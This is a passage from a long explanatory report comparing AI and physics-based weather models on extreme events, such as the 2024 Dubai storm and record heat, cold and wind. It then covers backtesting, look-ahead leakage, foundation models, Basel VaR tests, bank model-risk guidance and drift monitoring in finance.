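Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, an ECMWF newsletter article by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. Insured losses came to about $3 billion. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how two AI models had handled the storm. Rainfall averaged over a square 100 km across peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for the same square in the training data.

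GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, a model from China, got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead. Its forecast rose to 44 mm one day ahead.

The researchers think GraphCast's forecast for Dubai came from learning about similar storms elsewhere, which they call "translocation", although it looks like extrapolation. GraphCast's training data included storms of the same type that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To see whether translocation was possible, the researchers calculated how much a small change in the weather at each point on the globe would alter GraphCast's forecast for Dubai six hours later. Places from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific affected the forecast, although weather from most of that area couldn't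 physically reach Dubai in six hours. This is consistent with translocation, but proving it would require retraining GraphCast without the storms from other regions, which was too expensive.

The strongest storms in the world are a harder test, because a model cannot learn from stronger ones elsewhere. Sun and colleagues tested GraphCast on the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, it forecast only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Rarity and blur are both likely reasons for the shortfall. FuXi's Dubai forecast improved at one day ahead even though the event was just as rare, which suggests that blur caused much of its earlier error.

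The Dubai case also shows why it is hard to tell whether an event lies outside the data. The wind and the humidity were each high but not unprecedented for the area. Their combination had never occurred there, and it carried a record amount of moisture north. Checking one input at a time would not have flagged the event, while a check against Dubai's own history would have flagged it even though GraphCast's forecast was good.

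### Physics against AI on broken records

Showing which kind of model is better at extremes takes more than individual storms, and Zhang, Fischer, Zscheischler and Engelke (2026) made the first global comparison on record-breaking weather. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), they took local heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017, found later weather that broke them, and compared GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models forecast too few broken records and underestimated how far records would be broken, with larger errors when the margin was larger. In *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the work, Zhang said the AI models tend to stay within past extremes "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

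Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shows how much this verdict depends on the scoring. The paper compares HRES with three AI models on forecasts for 2022, made one to ten days ahead, over all land except Antarctica. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of actual records that the model missed, and the second is the share of its record forecasts that were false alarms.

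| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but it forecast too many heat records, while Aurora forecast too few. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES gave about 152 warnings and caught 53 of the records, and Aurora gave 38 warnings and caught 27. HRES's 114 extra warnings caught 26 more records, about one for every 4.3 warnings. For a user who takes both forecasts at face value, the extra warnings are worth acting on if catching a record saves more than 4.3 times the cost of a precaution. On these figures, a grid operator trying to avoid a blackout would probably choose HRES, while an event organiser who loses money on every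 cancellation might choose Aurora.

### How one set of forecasts can support opposite verdicts

HRES and the AI models in the table each give a single number. HRES calculates one possible future, while an AI model trained on squared error returns roughly the average of the possible futures.

For example, suppose the grid operator makes its five-day forecast on 100 occasions when the chance of a freeze is 10%, with no way to tell them apart in advance. About ten freezes will occur. If the operator simulates a single future each time, about ten of the simulations will also contain a freeze, but only about one will match a real freeze, leaving nine misses and nine false alarms. The average forecast is 58.5 GW every time, so it misses all ten freezes but raises no false alarms. The single simulation looks better to someone who checks only the ten real freezes, because it caught one, while the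 average looks better to someone who counts every error equally, because it made ten errors rather than 18. Neither is much use to the operator, who needs to know that the chance of a freeze is 10%.

Forecasters judged only on days when an extreme occurred do best by always forecasting extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on days with broken records, as Zhang and colleagues had done, HRES generally came first. When they used a score that also covers false alarms, HRES came last at longer lead times. But that score penalizes a false alarm more than the equivalent miss, a weighting few people responsible for hospitals in a heatwave would choose. If the record is 40°C, forecasting 38°C before a day of 42°C adds 4 penalty points, while forecasting 42°C before a day of 38°C adds 12.

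Larger errors on days that break the record by more are also weaker evidence of a ceiling than they seem. Even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low on days selected because they turned out hottest, and the gap grows as the selection becomes more extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that this would happen whether or not a model could extrapolate.

A forecast that understates extremes may still be a useful warning if its past errors are known. If days forecast at 36°C have often reached 40°C, a forecast of 36°C is a reason to prepare. Biegert, Allen and colleagues applied this idea in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026). For each place and lead time, they turned every single-number forecast into a range of outcomes with probabilities, based on what had followed higher and lower forecasts. They did this for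 the physics-based model HRES and three AI models on weather from 2020, then scored the probabilities given to values beyond the previous monthly records. GraphCast, one of the AI models, beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time.

This measures how good the forecasts could be after a correction, because the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they scored. In a smaller check with Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, and the ranking largely held for the most extreme 1% of outcomes. But a user needs many past extremes to fit such a correction. In the October comparison, which used a similar score on 2022 forecasts, HRES no longer consistently beat the AI models, though it didn't consistently lose to them either.

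### Comparing probabilities with probabilities

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible futures. The forecast probability of breaking a record is the share of those futures in which it is broken. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also works this way, with 50 futures, so researchers can compare the two kinds of forecast directly.

Two papers from October 2026 do this, and both use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record fell and 0 if not. They also use a score that measures the size of the extreme. If F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, x is the actual temperature and u is the old record, the score is

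∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz, taken over all z above u

where 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the actual temperature was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. It adds up the Brier scores for every temperature beyond the record. Forecasts lose points both for missing a record and for putting probability on one that doesn't occur.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested forecasts of record heat on land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% better than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen, the operational version of Google's GenCast, was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9% to 16%,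 so a correctable error accounted for much of its trouble with missed records. But the correction improved its Brier score by only 14%, well short of the AI models' gains.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on the size-sensitive score, by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three models were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

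For heat, however, nearly all of WeatherNext 2's gain at two days came from cases where no record was broken and the physics-based ensemble had put too much probability on one. When records were broken, WeatherNext 2 was hardly better at forecasting by how much. The gain for cold was more useful to someone preparing for extremes, because WeatherNext 2's average penalty on the most extreme cold records was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. Its lead on the most extreme heat records looks larger, at 55% to 62%, but is based on only 28 cases, some of them probably neighbouring places in the same heatwave.

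The choice of reference data also affects both results. Temperature isn't measured everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions, which differ. Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 796,000 in the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its forecasts, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Their AI models lost most of their advantage when measured against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting three days ahead whether a record would be broken. In contrast, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that models trained on ERA5 generally lost their lead on heat records when measured against a different reference.

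Wessel and colleagues also ran a more independent check against 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble at three days and 19% better at three and a half. But half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. This is partly because a forecast covers an area several kilometres across, while a thermometer measures one spot. A grid operator or insurer who needs local extremes would still have to correct for this difference.

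Leaving cyclones out of FourCastNet's training data made its forecasts much worse, but results look more encouraging when the training data include them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than they had globally.

The evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI models fail when weather breaks a local record. For heat, the best probabilistic models are at least as good as the leading physics-based ensemble, while for wind the result depends on the model. None of these comparisons tests an event stronger than anything of its kind in the worldwide training data. The best evidence on such events is still the experiment that withheld cyclones from the training data, which suggests that models do fail on them.

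### What carries over to markets

The same limits apply to financial models. A decision tree that forecasts loan losses stops raising its forecast once conditions are worse than the worst year in its data, and a model trained on squared error averages a small chance of a crash into an ordinary-looking return. Sales presentations for forecasting tools often cite accuracy scores like those that hid FourCastNet's weakness. A risk manager should therefore ask for a probability of the bad outcome, and should ask the vendor whether its test counted false alarms.

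Translocation, in which a weather model learns from storms in another ocean, also has a counterpart in finance. Bluwstein and colleagues pooled data from different countries largely to learn from events elsewhere, and developers of time-series foundation models count on a similar transfer between data series. The cyclone experiment suggests that this works when the same mechanism produces the events. A bank that has never been through a property crash may learn something from another country's crash, but probably less from a currency crisis that caused losses of the same size.

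Finance, however, lacks much of what makes weather forecasting succeed. A single year of weather supplied hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases, though many came from the same heatwaves, while Bluwstein and colleagues had only 49 crises. Weather researchers can also fill gaps in the record with simulations based on known equations, but economists have no equally reliable equations for a panic. Forecasts can also change how markets behave, because traders sell when they expect a crash, but they do not change how the atmosphere works.

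Grid operators and insurers have to account for both physical processes and human choices. A storm follows physical laws, but the loss depends on what people have built in its path, and electricity demand depends on how people heat their homes. A better weather model may correctly forecast −20°C five days ahead, but if the operator feeds that temperature into a decision tree trained on milder winters, the demand forecast will still be 59 GW.

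## Testing a model before it is used

A *backtest* compares a model's forecasts for past periods with what happened. It is usually the best evidence a firm can get before it relies on a model, but it is easy to do badly. The people running the test know how the past turned out, and that knowledge can reach the model through the choice of data or settings, or through the model's training. A good backtest gives the model only the information its users would have had on the day of each forecast.

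### Splitting the record by time

Splitting a record at random into training and test data, as Bluwstein and colleagues did with their crisis data, makes the test easier than real forecasting. Suppose a grid operator splits its record of daily demand this way, and the record includes a cold spell that lasted from Monday to Friday. The model may train on Tuesday and Thursday and then be tested on Wednesday, so it only has to fill a gap. In real use, it would have to forecast Wednesday without Thursday's data.

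The usual remedy is walk-forward testing, in which the tester trains the model on everything up to the end of one year, forecasts the next year, adds that year to the training data and repeats. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested models of daily share returns this way. They trained on 1990 to 2000 to forecast 2001, then on 1990 to 2001 to forecast 2002, and continued up to 2023. This gave 23 test years, each forecast by a model that had not trained on it.

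Some forecasts also need a gap between the training data and the test data. Suppose a lender wants to test a model that predicts whether borrowers will default within twelve months, using loans made in January 2020. Nobody knew then how loans made in December 2019 would turn out, because their twelve months ran through the first year of the pandemic. The training data therefore have to stop with loans made around the end of 2018.

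The list of companies in the data can leak information too. If an investor put equal amounts into 100 companies ten years ago, and 90 gained 8% while ten went bankrupt and lost everything, the investor lost 2.8% overall. A tester who uses today's list of companies finds only the 90 survivors and reports a gain of 8%. Rahimikia and colleagues kept companies in their US data until they left the stock exchange, and assumed a final loss of 30% when the last return was missing.

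Each time a firm reuses its test data, a pass also becomes weaker evidence that a model works. If 100 worthless models each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. A firm should keep a record of everything it tried and save some data for a single final test. Rahimikia and colleagues tuned their benchmark models on data from before the first test year, then kept those settings for all 23 years.

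### Holding out whole crises

A walk-forward test may contain only one or two crises, and a good average over the other years can hide poor results during those crises. To get more evidence, the tester can remove one crisis from the training data, along with the months before and after it and the same period in other countries. The tester then trains the model on the remaining data, tests it on the missing crisis, and repeats the process for every crisis in the record. Sun and colleagues' experiment with tropical cyclones used the same idea.

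This test shows how the model might perform in a crisis missing from its training data. It doesn't show what the model would have forecast at the time, because it lets the model train on later years. A firm also needs a test that trains the model only on earlier data. The firm should report results for each crisis separately, since an average over four or five crises could depend mostly on one of them.

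Every test needs a simple benchmark. A grid operator might assume that demand will be the same as at this hour last week, and a trader might assume a return of zero. The table compares a hypothetical lender's model with a rule that each month's losses will equal the previous month's. The figures are average errors in millions over 120 months, six of them in a crisis.

| | Model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
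| 114 ordinary months | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 crisis months | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| All 120 months | 1.95 | 2.03 |

The model does better than the simple rule on the overall average but much worse in the crisis. This may not matter to a lender that uses the model to plan staffing, but one that uses it to decide how much capital to hold should probably prefer the simple rule or look for a better model. The report should also count false alarms in the ordinary months to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

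### The Basel traffic-light test

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a standard test for banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models in 1996. The bank counts the *exceedances*, the days in the past 250 trading days on which it lost more than its daily 99% VaR forecast. A correct model should have about 2.5 of them.

Up to four exceedances put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the original rules, a bank in the green zone multiplied its VaR by three to calculate its capital requirement. The multiplier rose in steps from 3.4 to 3.85 in the yellow zone and was four in the red zone.

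If the days are independent and the true chance of an exceedance is p, the probability of exactly k exceedances is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up these probabilities gives the chance that a model lands in each zone.

| True exceedance rate | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as claimed | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
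| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A red result is strong evidence that a model is bad. A green result is weak evidence that a model is good, because a model whose losses exceed the bound twice as often as it predicts still gets a green result 44% of the time.

A stricter limit would reject too many correct models. If the green zone ended at two exceedances, only 12% of models with a true rate of 2% would pass, but 46% of correct models would fail. More data would help. With a limit of 15 exceedances over 1,000 trading days, about 5% of correct models would fail and about 15% of models with a true rate of 2% would pass. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and the bank's portfolio and market conditions may change in that time.

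The test is even weaker for rarer losses. Suppose a bank claims that losses will exceed a bound on only 0.1% of days. If the claim is correct, the chance of a year without exceedances is 78%. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is still 61%. A year without exceedances is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the claim is correct, so it is weak evidence for the model.

Some banks also test a bound that losses should exceed on 5% of days. This gives them 12 or 13 expected exceedances a year, so it can expose a bad model sooner. But it tests everyday losses, and a model that estimates those well can still be badly wrong about the worst day in ten years.

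### When the exceedances come, and how large they are

Counting exceedances ignores their timing. Suppose a model has ten exceedances in 1,000 days, the number expected for a 99% VaR, but four of them come on the day after another exceedance. The chance of an exceedance is then 40% after a day with one and about 0.6% after any other day. The model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile, and its users could suffer several large losses in a row. In 1998, the econometrician Peter Christoffersen proposed a formal test of whether an exceedance today changes the chance of another tomorrow.

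The count also leaves out the size of the losses. The hypothetical portfolio in the first section had ten losses above its VaR, averaging 5.0 million. If the bank's model had forecast an expected shortfall of 4.0 million, the actual figure would be 25% higher, which looks like a serious error. But that result depends on a single day. Without the worst loss, the average is 3.9 million and the forecast looks fine.

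The Basel Committee has moved market-risk capital from VaR to expected shortfall, but its backtests still count the days when losses exceed VaR. Counting these days is easier than testing expected shortfall, and one giant loss cannot dominate the result. However, the test provides little information about the extreme losses the capital is meant to cover.

Artificial data can partly make up for the scarcity of extreme losses in real data. A tester can simulate a million days from a formula with a known tail, insert sudden jumps or changes in volatility, and check how often losses exceed the model's bound. Losses should exceed a 99% bound on about 10,000 of those days, enough to reveal even a small error. This is a good way to find faulty code or a model that reacts too slowly, but it can't show that real markets follow the formula.

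### Models that remember the crisis

*Look-ahead leakage* occurs when a model in a backtest has information from after the date of its forecast. Language models are especially prone to it because they train on text that describes how past events turned out. If someone gives a model news from August 2008 and asks what will happen to the bank Lehman Brothers, a correct answer may come from memory.

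A model's memory of past events probably distorts tests most when those events are shocks, because people write so much about them. Suppose a fund gains an average of 0.03% a day over 2,500 days, including ten crash days on which it loses 7% each. Its total gain is 75% if we ignore compounding. A model that remembered the crashes and sold before them would raise the total to 145%. It would need no skill on the other 2,490 days, and its record would suggest that it could predict crashes.

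In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa tested whether language models use knowledge of later events when making predictions. They looked for predictions that nobody could have made from the information in the prompt. In one test, they gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from before the pandemic and asked what risks lay ahead, and its answers included Covid-19. In another, the model picked election winners from the candidates' biographies more accurately than the biographies could explain. They also warn against relying on an instruction to ignore later events, since the user can't check whether the model has followed it.

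*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined trading agents built on language models. Their high backtest returns largely disappeared in periods after the models' training text ended. This is consistent with leakage, where the training text includes information about the outcomes being tested, but markets also change between periods, so the fall doesn't prove leakage. A tester can separate the two effects by running a simple trading rule over the same periods. If an agent beats the index by 20 percentage points before the training cutoff and by 2 after it, while the rule's lead falls from 6 points to 3, the change in the market doesn't explain about 15 points of the agent's 18-point fall.

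Memory is only one reason published backtests look too good. Another is that they have often covered short periods and a few well-known companies. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a testing framework that covers two decades and more than 100 shares. On this test, the advantage that earlier studies had reported for language-model strategies shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when markets fell, so they lost heavily in downturns, which matter most here.

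Researchers can prevent leakage by training a language model only on text from before a given date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used models trained this way to predict next-day share returns from news. The results were about as good as those of a much larger model with no date limit, so the paper concluded that leakage was modest in this task. Paul Glasserman and Chenyu Lin had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. When they removed company names from headlines, a language model's trading signals improved on past data, apparently because its general knowledge of the companies had interfered with its analysis of the headlines.

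These results are consistent with Sarkar and Vafa's because the tasks differ. A model needs little memory of history to judge whether a headline is good news for tomorrow's share price, and few people write about an ordinary company's return on an ordinary day. A model asked which risks threaten the economy next year is more likely to recall a famous event, so a low leakage estimate on the first task doesn't show that leakage will be low on the second.

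The safest test uses only events that happened after the training text ends, but this leaves very few shocks. Six months contain about 125 trading days, and losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR once or twice in that time. If the developer then updates the model with newer text, the test has to start again.

### Foundation models against simple benchmarks

Rahimikia and colleagues point out that public time-series foundation models, which learn from numbers rather than text, may also have trained on data from the years used to test them. This should make the models look better than they are, yet most of them did poorly.

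In the November 2026 version of their paper, the researchers compared three ways of using these models to forecast the next day's return on US shares, relative to a safe interest rate. They used existing models unchanged, *fine-tuned* them by training them further on share returns, or trained new ones from scratch on share returns alone. The new models were smaller because the researchers had to retrain them for each test year. The main benchmark was CatBoost, a widely used method that builds boosted decision trees.

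They measured accuracy against a forecast of zero. If r is the actual return and r̂ the forecast, the score for each year is

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²

A positive score means the model beat the zero forecast. The researchers also ranked shares by forecast each day, bought the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth. They judged the profits by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by the volatility of returns. The table shows results before trading costs for models given the past 512 trading days of returns.

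| Model | R² | Direction correct | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, off the shelf | −1.37% | 51.0% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59% | 51.4% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, off the shelf | −2.80% | 49.8% | −1.5% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 50.0% | −4.1% | −0.73 |
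| TimesFM, from scratch | −14.75% | 51.1% | 30.1% | 3.61 |

Every model in the table, including CatBoost, had a higher squared error than a forecast of zero every day. The fine-tuned TimesFM had about two and a half times the squared error of the zero forecast. Fine-tuning is the usual remedy when a foundation model does poorly on a new task, but it made the results at this window worse for both models.

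Training from scratch on financial data worked much better, and more data helped further. Training TimesFM on global returns together with company characteristics such as profitability and debt raised its Sharpe ratio to 7.62, above CatBoost's. Adding artificial series instead of the company data brought similar gains. The poor results of the off-the-shelf models therefore show that patterns learned from other data may not transfer, not that this kind of model is unsuited to finance.

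The profits come largely from small companies. When the researchers weighted shares by company size, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.32. The strategy also trades every day. With trading costs of 0.2%, only some of the models they checked stayed profitable, and with costs of 0.4% none did.

A model can also rank shares well while being badly wrong about the size of their moves. Toto, another off-the-shelf model, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10, close to CatBoost's, but its squared error was more than twice that of the zero forecast. A trader who only needs to know which shares will do best might accept this, but a risk manager who needs to know how much the bank could lose should not accept it.

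Testers can easily use hindsight by accident. When off-the-shelf Chronos had only five days of returns to work from, trading on its forecasts lost money so consistently that doing the opposite would have been very profitable before costs. The forecasts appear to have extended recent moves, while daily returns tend to reverse. The researchers kept the losses in their results because an investor would have had to know in advance to reverse the signal.

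In *FinCast*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a finance model they developed, which has a billion parameters and was trained on more than 20 billion data points from shares, currencies, futures and other markets. They claim average errors 20% lower than those of competing models without further training on the test data, and 23% lower than those of models trained for the task. These averages don't show how the model performs in a crash.

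### Testing the tail itself

Forecasting VaR is a different problem from forecasting average returns. Returns are nearly impossible to predict from one day to the next, but volatility is much easier to predict because large moves come in clusters. Anubha Goel, Puneet Pasricha and Juho Kanniainen tested TimesFM on VaR in *Time-Series Foundation Model for Value-at-Risk* (2024), using the S&P 100 index and its member shares. Over about eight and a half years of test data, the fine-tuned version came closer to the right number of exceedances than traditional methods. On a score that also counts the size of the misses, it was about as good as the best traditional model. TimesFM did worse without fine-tuning.

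This result is more favorable to foundation models than the results on returns, and it suggests that a bank should test them on the task it plans to use them for. But the rarest losses in the test were those expected on 1% of days, so it provides little evidence about a once-in-a-decade crash.

In *TailDART*, Chiang and Cambria (2026) present a newer model that they claim is especially robust in volatile markets. It is small, with 2.68 million parameters, and forecasts a full probability distribution, with a choice of fat-tailed curves. They tested it on 73 financial series, including currencies, shares and bonds. Three larger models had lower average errors on daily, weekly and monthly data, but TailDART was faster than all three.

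The main comparison doesn't test how well the models forecast the tail, because it uses only the median of each forecast distribution. One of the scores divides a model's error by that of a naive forecast, which in the usual version repeats the last value. This is a weak benchmark for returns. If returns are independent and follow a normal curve, forecasting zero every time would score about 0.71 in a long test. The models in the comparison scored between 0.80 and 0.91, so those scores alone don't show that any of them beats a forecast of zero. Chiang and Cambria also say they can't rule out overlap between the training and test data.

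### What supervisors expect

From 2011, US banks tested models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the letter to the 2008 crisis, which came after banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

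SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. A bank checks whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compares its outputs with real outcomes, and keeps monitoring it as markets, customers and products change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely. If results differ too much from what the bank expected, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

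The guidance mentions backtests and tests on later periods, but sets no minimum number of days or exceedances. It says substantial risk can remain even after rigorous validation. Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code or data secret. This is difficult with foundation models, because a bank that doesn't know what data a model was trained on can't rule out leakage.

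Banks should also assess the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods, because testing each model separately does not show how often they fail together. Suppose a bank has separate models for loan losses, trading losses and cash needs, and each fails in one year out of 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 years. If they all fail because each assumes that house prices won't fall nationwide, they fail together once in 20 years.

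SR 26-2 says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. It covers other machine learning, so it applies to a credit model built with CatBoost but not to a language model that recommends loans. The footnote that sets out the exclusion doesn't define generative AI, so people could disagree about whether it excludes models such as Chronos. Chronos forecasts numbers, but it uses a language-model design and generates possible futures one step at a time.

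The American Banker article accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed them without replacing them. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems, and that the bank will have to work out the answer itself. The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the US government's new term for AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks, but suggests stronger controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. A simple program that can move money may need closer oversight than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

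In its framework, the OCC also recognises that a single test before launch may not be enough for a system that gives different answers to the same question or changes when a vendor updates it (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026). For example, a language model that a bank validates in March may have changed by June because the vendor updated it.

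State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published its own guide for examiners, with questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The guide may matter more than SR 26-2 to many smaller banks.

In April, federal regulators also promised to request public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied SR 26-2. The request was still planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. A separate FDIC request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, concerns examinations of banks' computer systems rather than model testing.

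The UK takes a broader approach. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations for managing model risk in a 2023 statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects each of these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The statement counts methods with qualitative outputs as models and does not exclude generative AI. If one of these banks uses a language model to sort borrowers into risk grades, the regulator can expect it to validate that system along with its older credit models.

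## Noticing that conditions have changed

A model that passed its tests in January may be wrong by June if conditions change in between. Regulators expect banks to keep monitoring their models for this reason. But even a good model's forecasts are sometimes poor for a week, so an alarm triggered by every bad week will often be false. If the alarm requires proof that the model has stopped working, it may come after most of the loss has happened.

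### Inputs, relations and errors

Inputs are the quickest thing to check. A lender knows the income of today's applicants today, but may have to wait a year to learn who defaults. A common measure of change is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into bands and compares each band's share of recent cases, a, with its share of the training data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

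The index is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose applicants with low, middle and high incomes made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the training data and now make up 15%, 45% and 40%. The index is then about 0.13. A common rule of thumb is to investigate values above 0.1 and to treat those above 0.25 as a large change.

The rule works badly on small samples. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring periods, found that the index often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 cases. With ten bands and no real change, the index will exceed 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time in a sample of 100 cases, but only about 2% of the time in a sample of 200.

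Inputs can also change harmlessly, and a model can fail while its inputs look normal because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Engineers often call a change in the inputs data drift and a change in that relation concept drift. To look for concept drift, an analyst can refit the relation on recent data and compare it with the old one. For example, a correlation between shares and bonds estimated from sixty days of returns has a typical error of about 0.13. That is precise enough to detect a move from −0.3 to +0.3 within three months, but not a move from −0.3 to −0.2.

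The model's errors are the most direct evidence that conditions have changed, since they reveal any change that harms the forecasts. But they can be measured only once the outcomes are known, which takes a day for electricity demand and a year for a twelve-month default forecast. It helps to check errors separately for each group. In *Model Risk Under CECL*, Canals-Cerdá (2026) studied more than 20 years of US car loans and found that loss models may not deteriorate equally for all groups of borrowers, so errors in one group can give early warning of wider trouble.

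### Delay against false alarms

Suppose a risk manager has a bound that losses should exceed on 5% of days, and raises an alarm if they exceed it on at least three days out of ten. If the model is still correct and the days are independent, the chance of an alarm in any ten-day window is 1.2%. If the true rate has risen to 30%, the chance is 62%. The table shows how more and less sensitive alarms perform if the manager checks once at the end of each ten-day window.

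| Alarm at | False alarm, per window | Rise to 30% caught, per window | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 misses | 8.6% | 85% | 116 days | 12 days |
| 3 misses | 1.2% | 62% | 870 days | 16 days |
| 4 misses | 0.1% | 35% | 9,720 days | 29 days |

If each monitor gives one false alarm every 870 trading days, or about three and a half years, a bank that monitors 100 models will get about 29 false alarms a year. Staff who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing start to ignore them or switch them off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The usual statistical remedy, the Bonferroni correction, sets a stricter threshold for each alarm as the number of monitors grows. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that the correction cut false alarms substantially but often made the detectors miss real changes.

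A running score called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) works better than counting misses within fixed windows. Each miss adds ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 1.79 to the score and each day without a miss subtracts ln(0.95/0.70) ≈ 0.31, but the score never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold h. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, cites a classic result that the average time between false alarms is at least about eʰ, while the delay in detecting a change grows only in proportion to h. In this example, raising h by 2.3 multiplies that minimum average time by ten and adds about seven days to the delay.

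The alarm works this well only if we know what kind of change to expect. If misses rise to just 10%, twice the intended rate, the score above falls by about 0.1 a day on average, so the alarm may take a very long time to go off.

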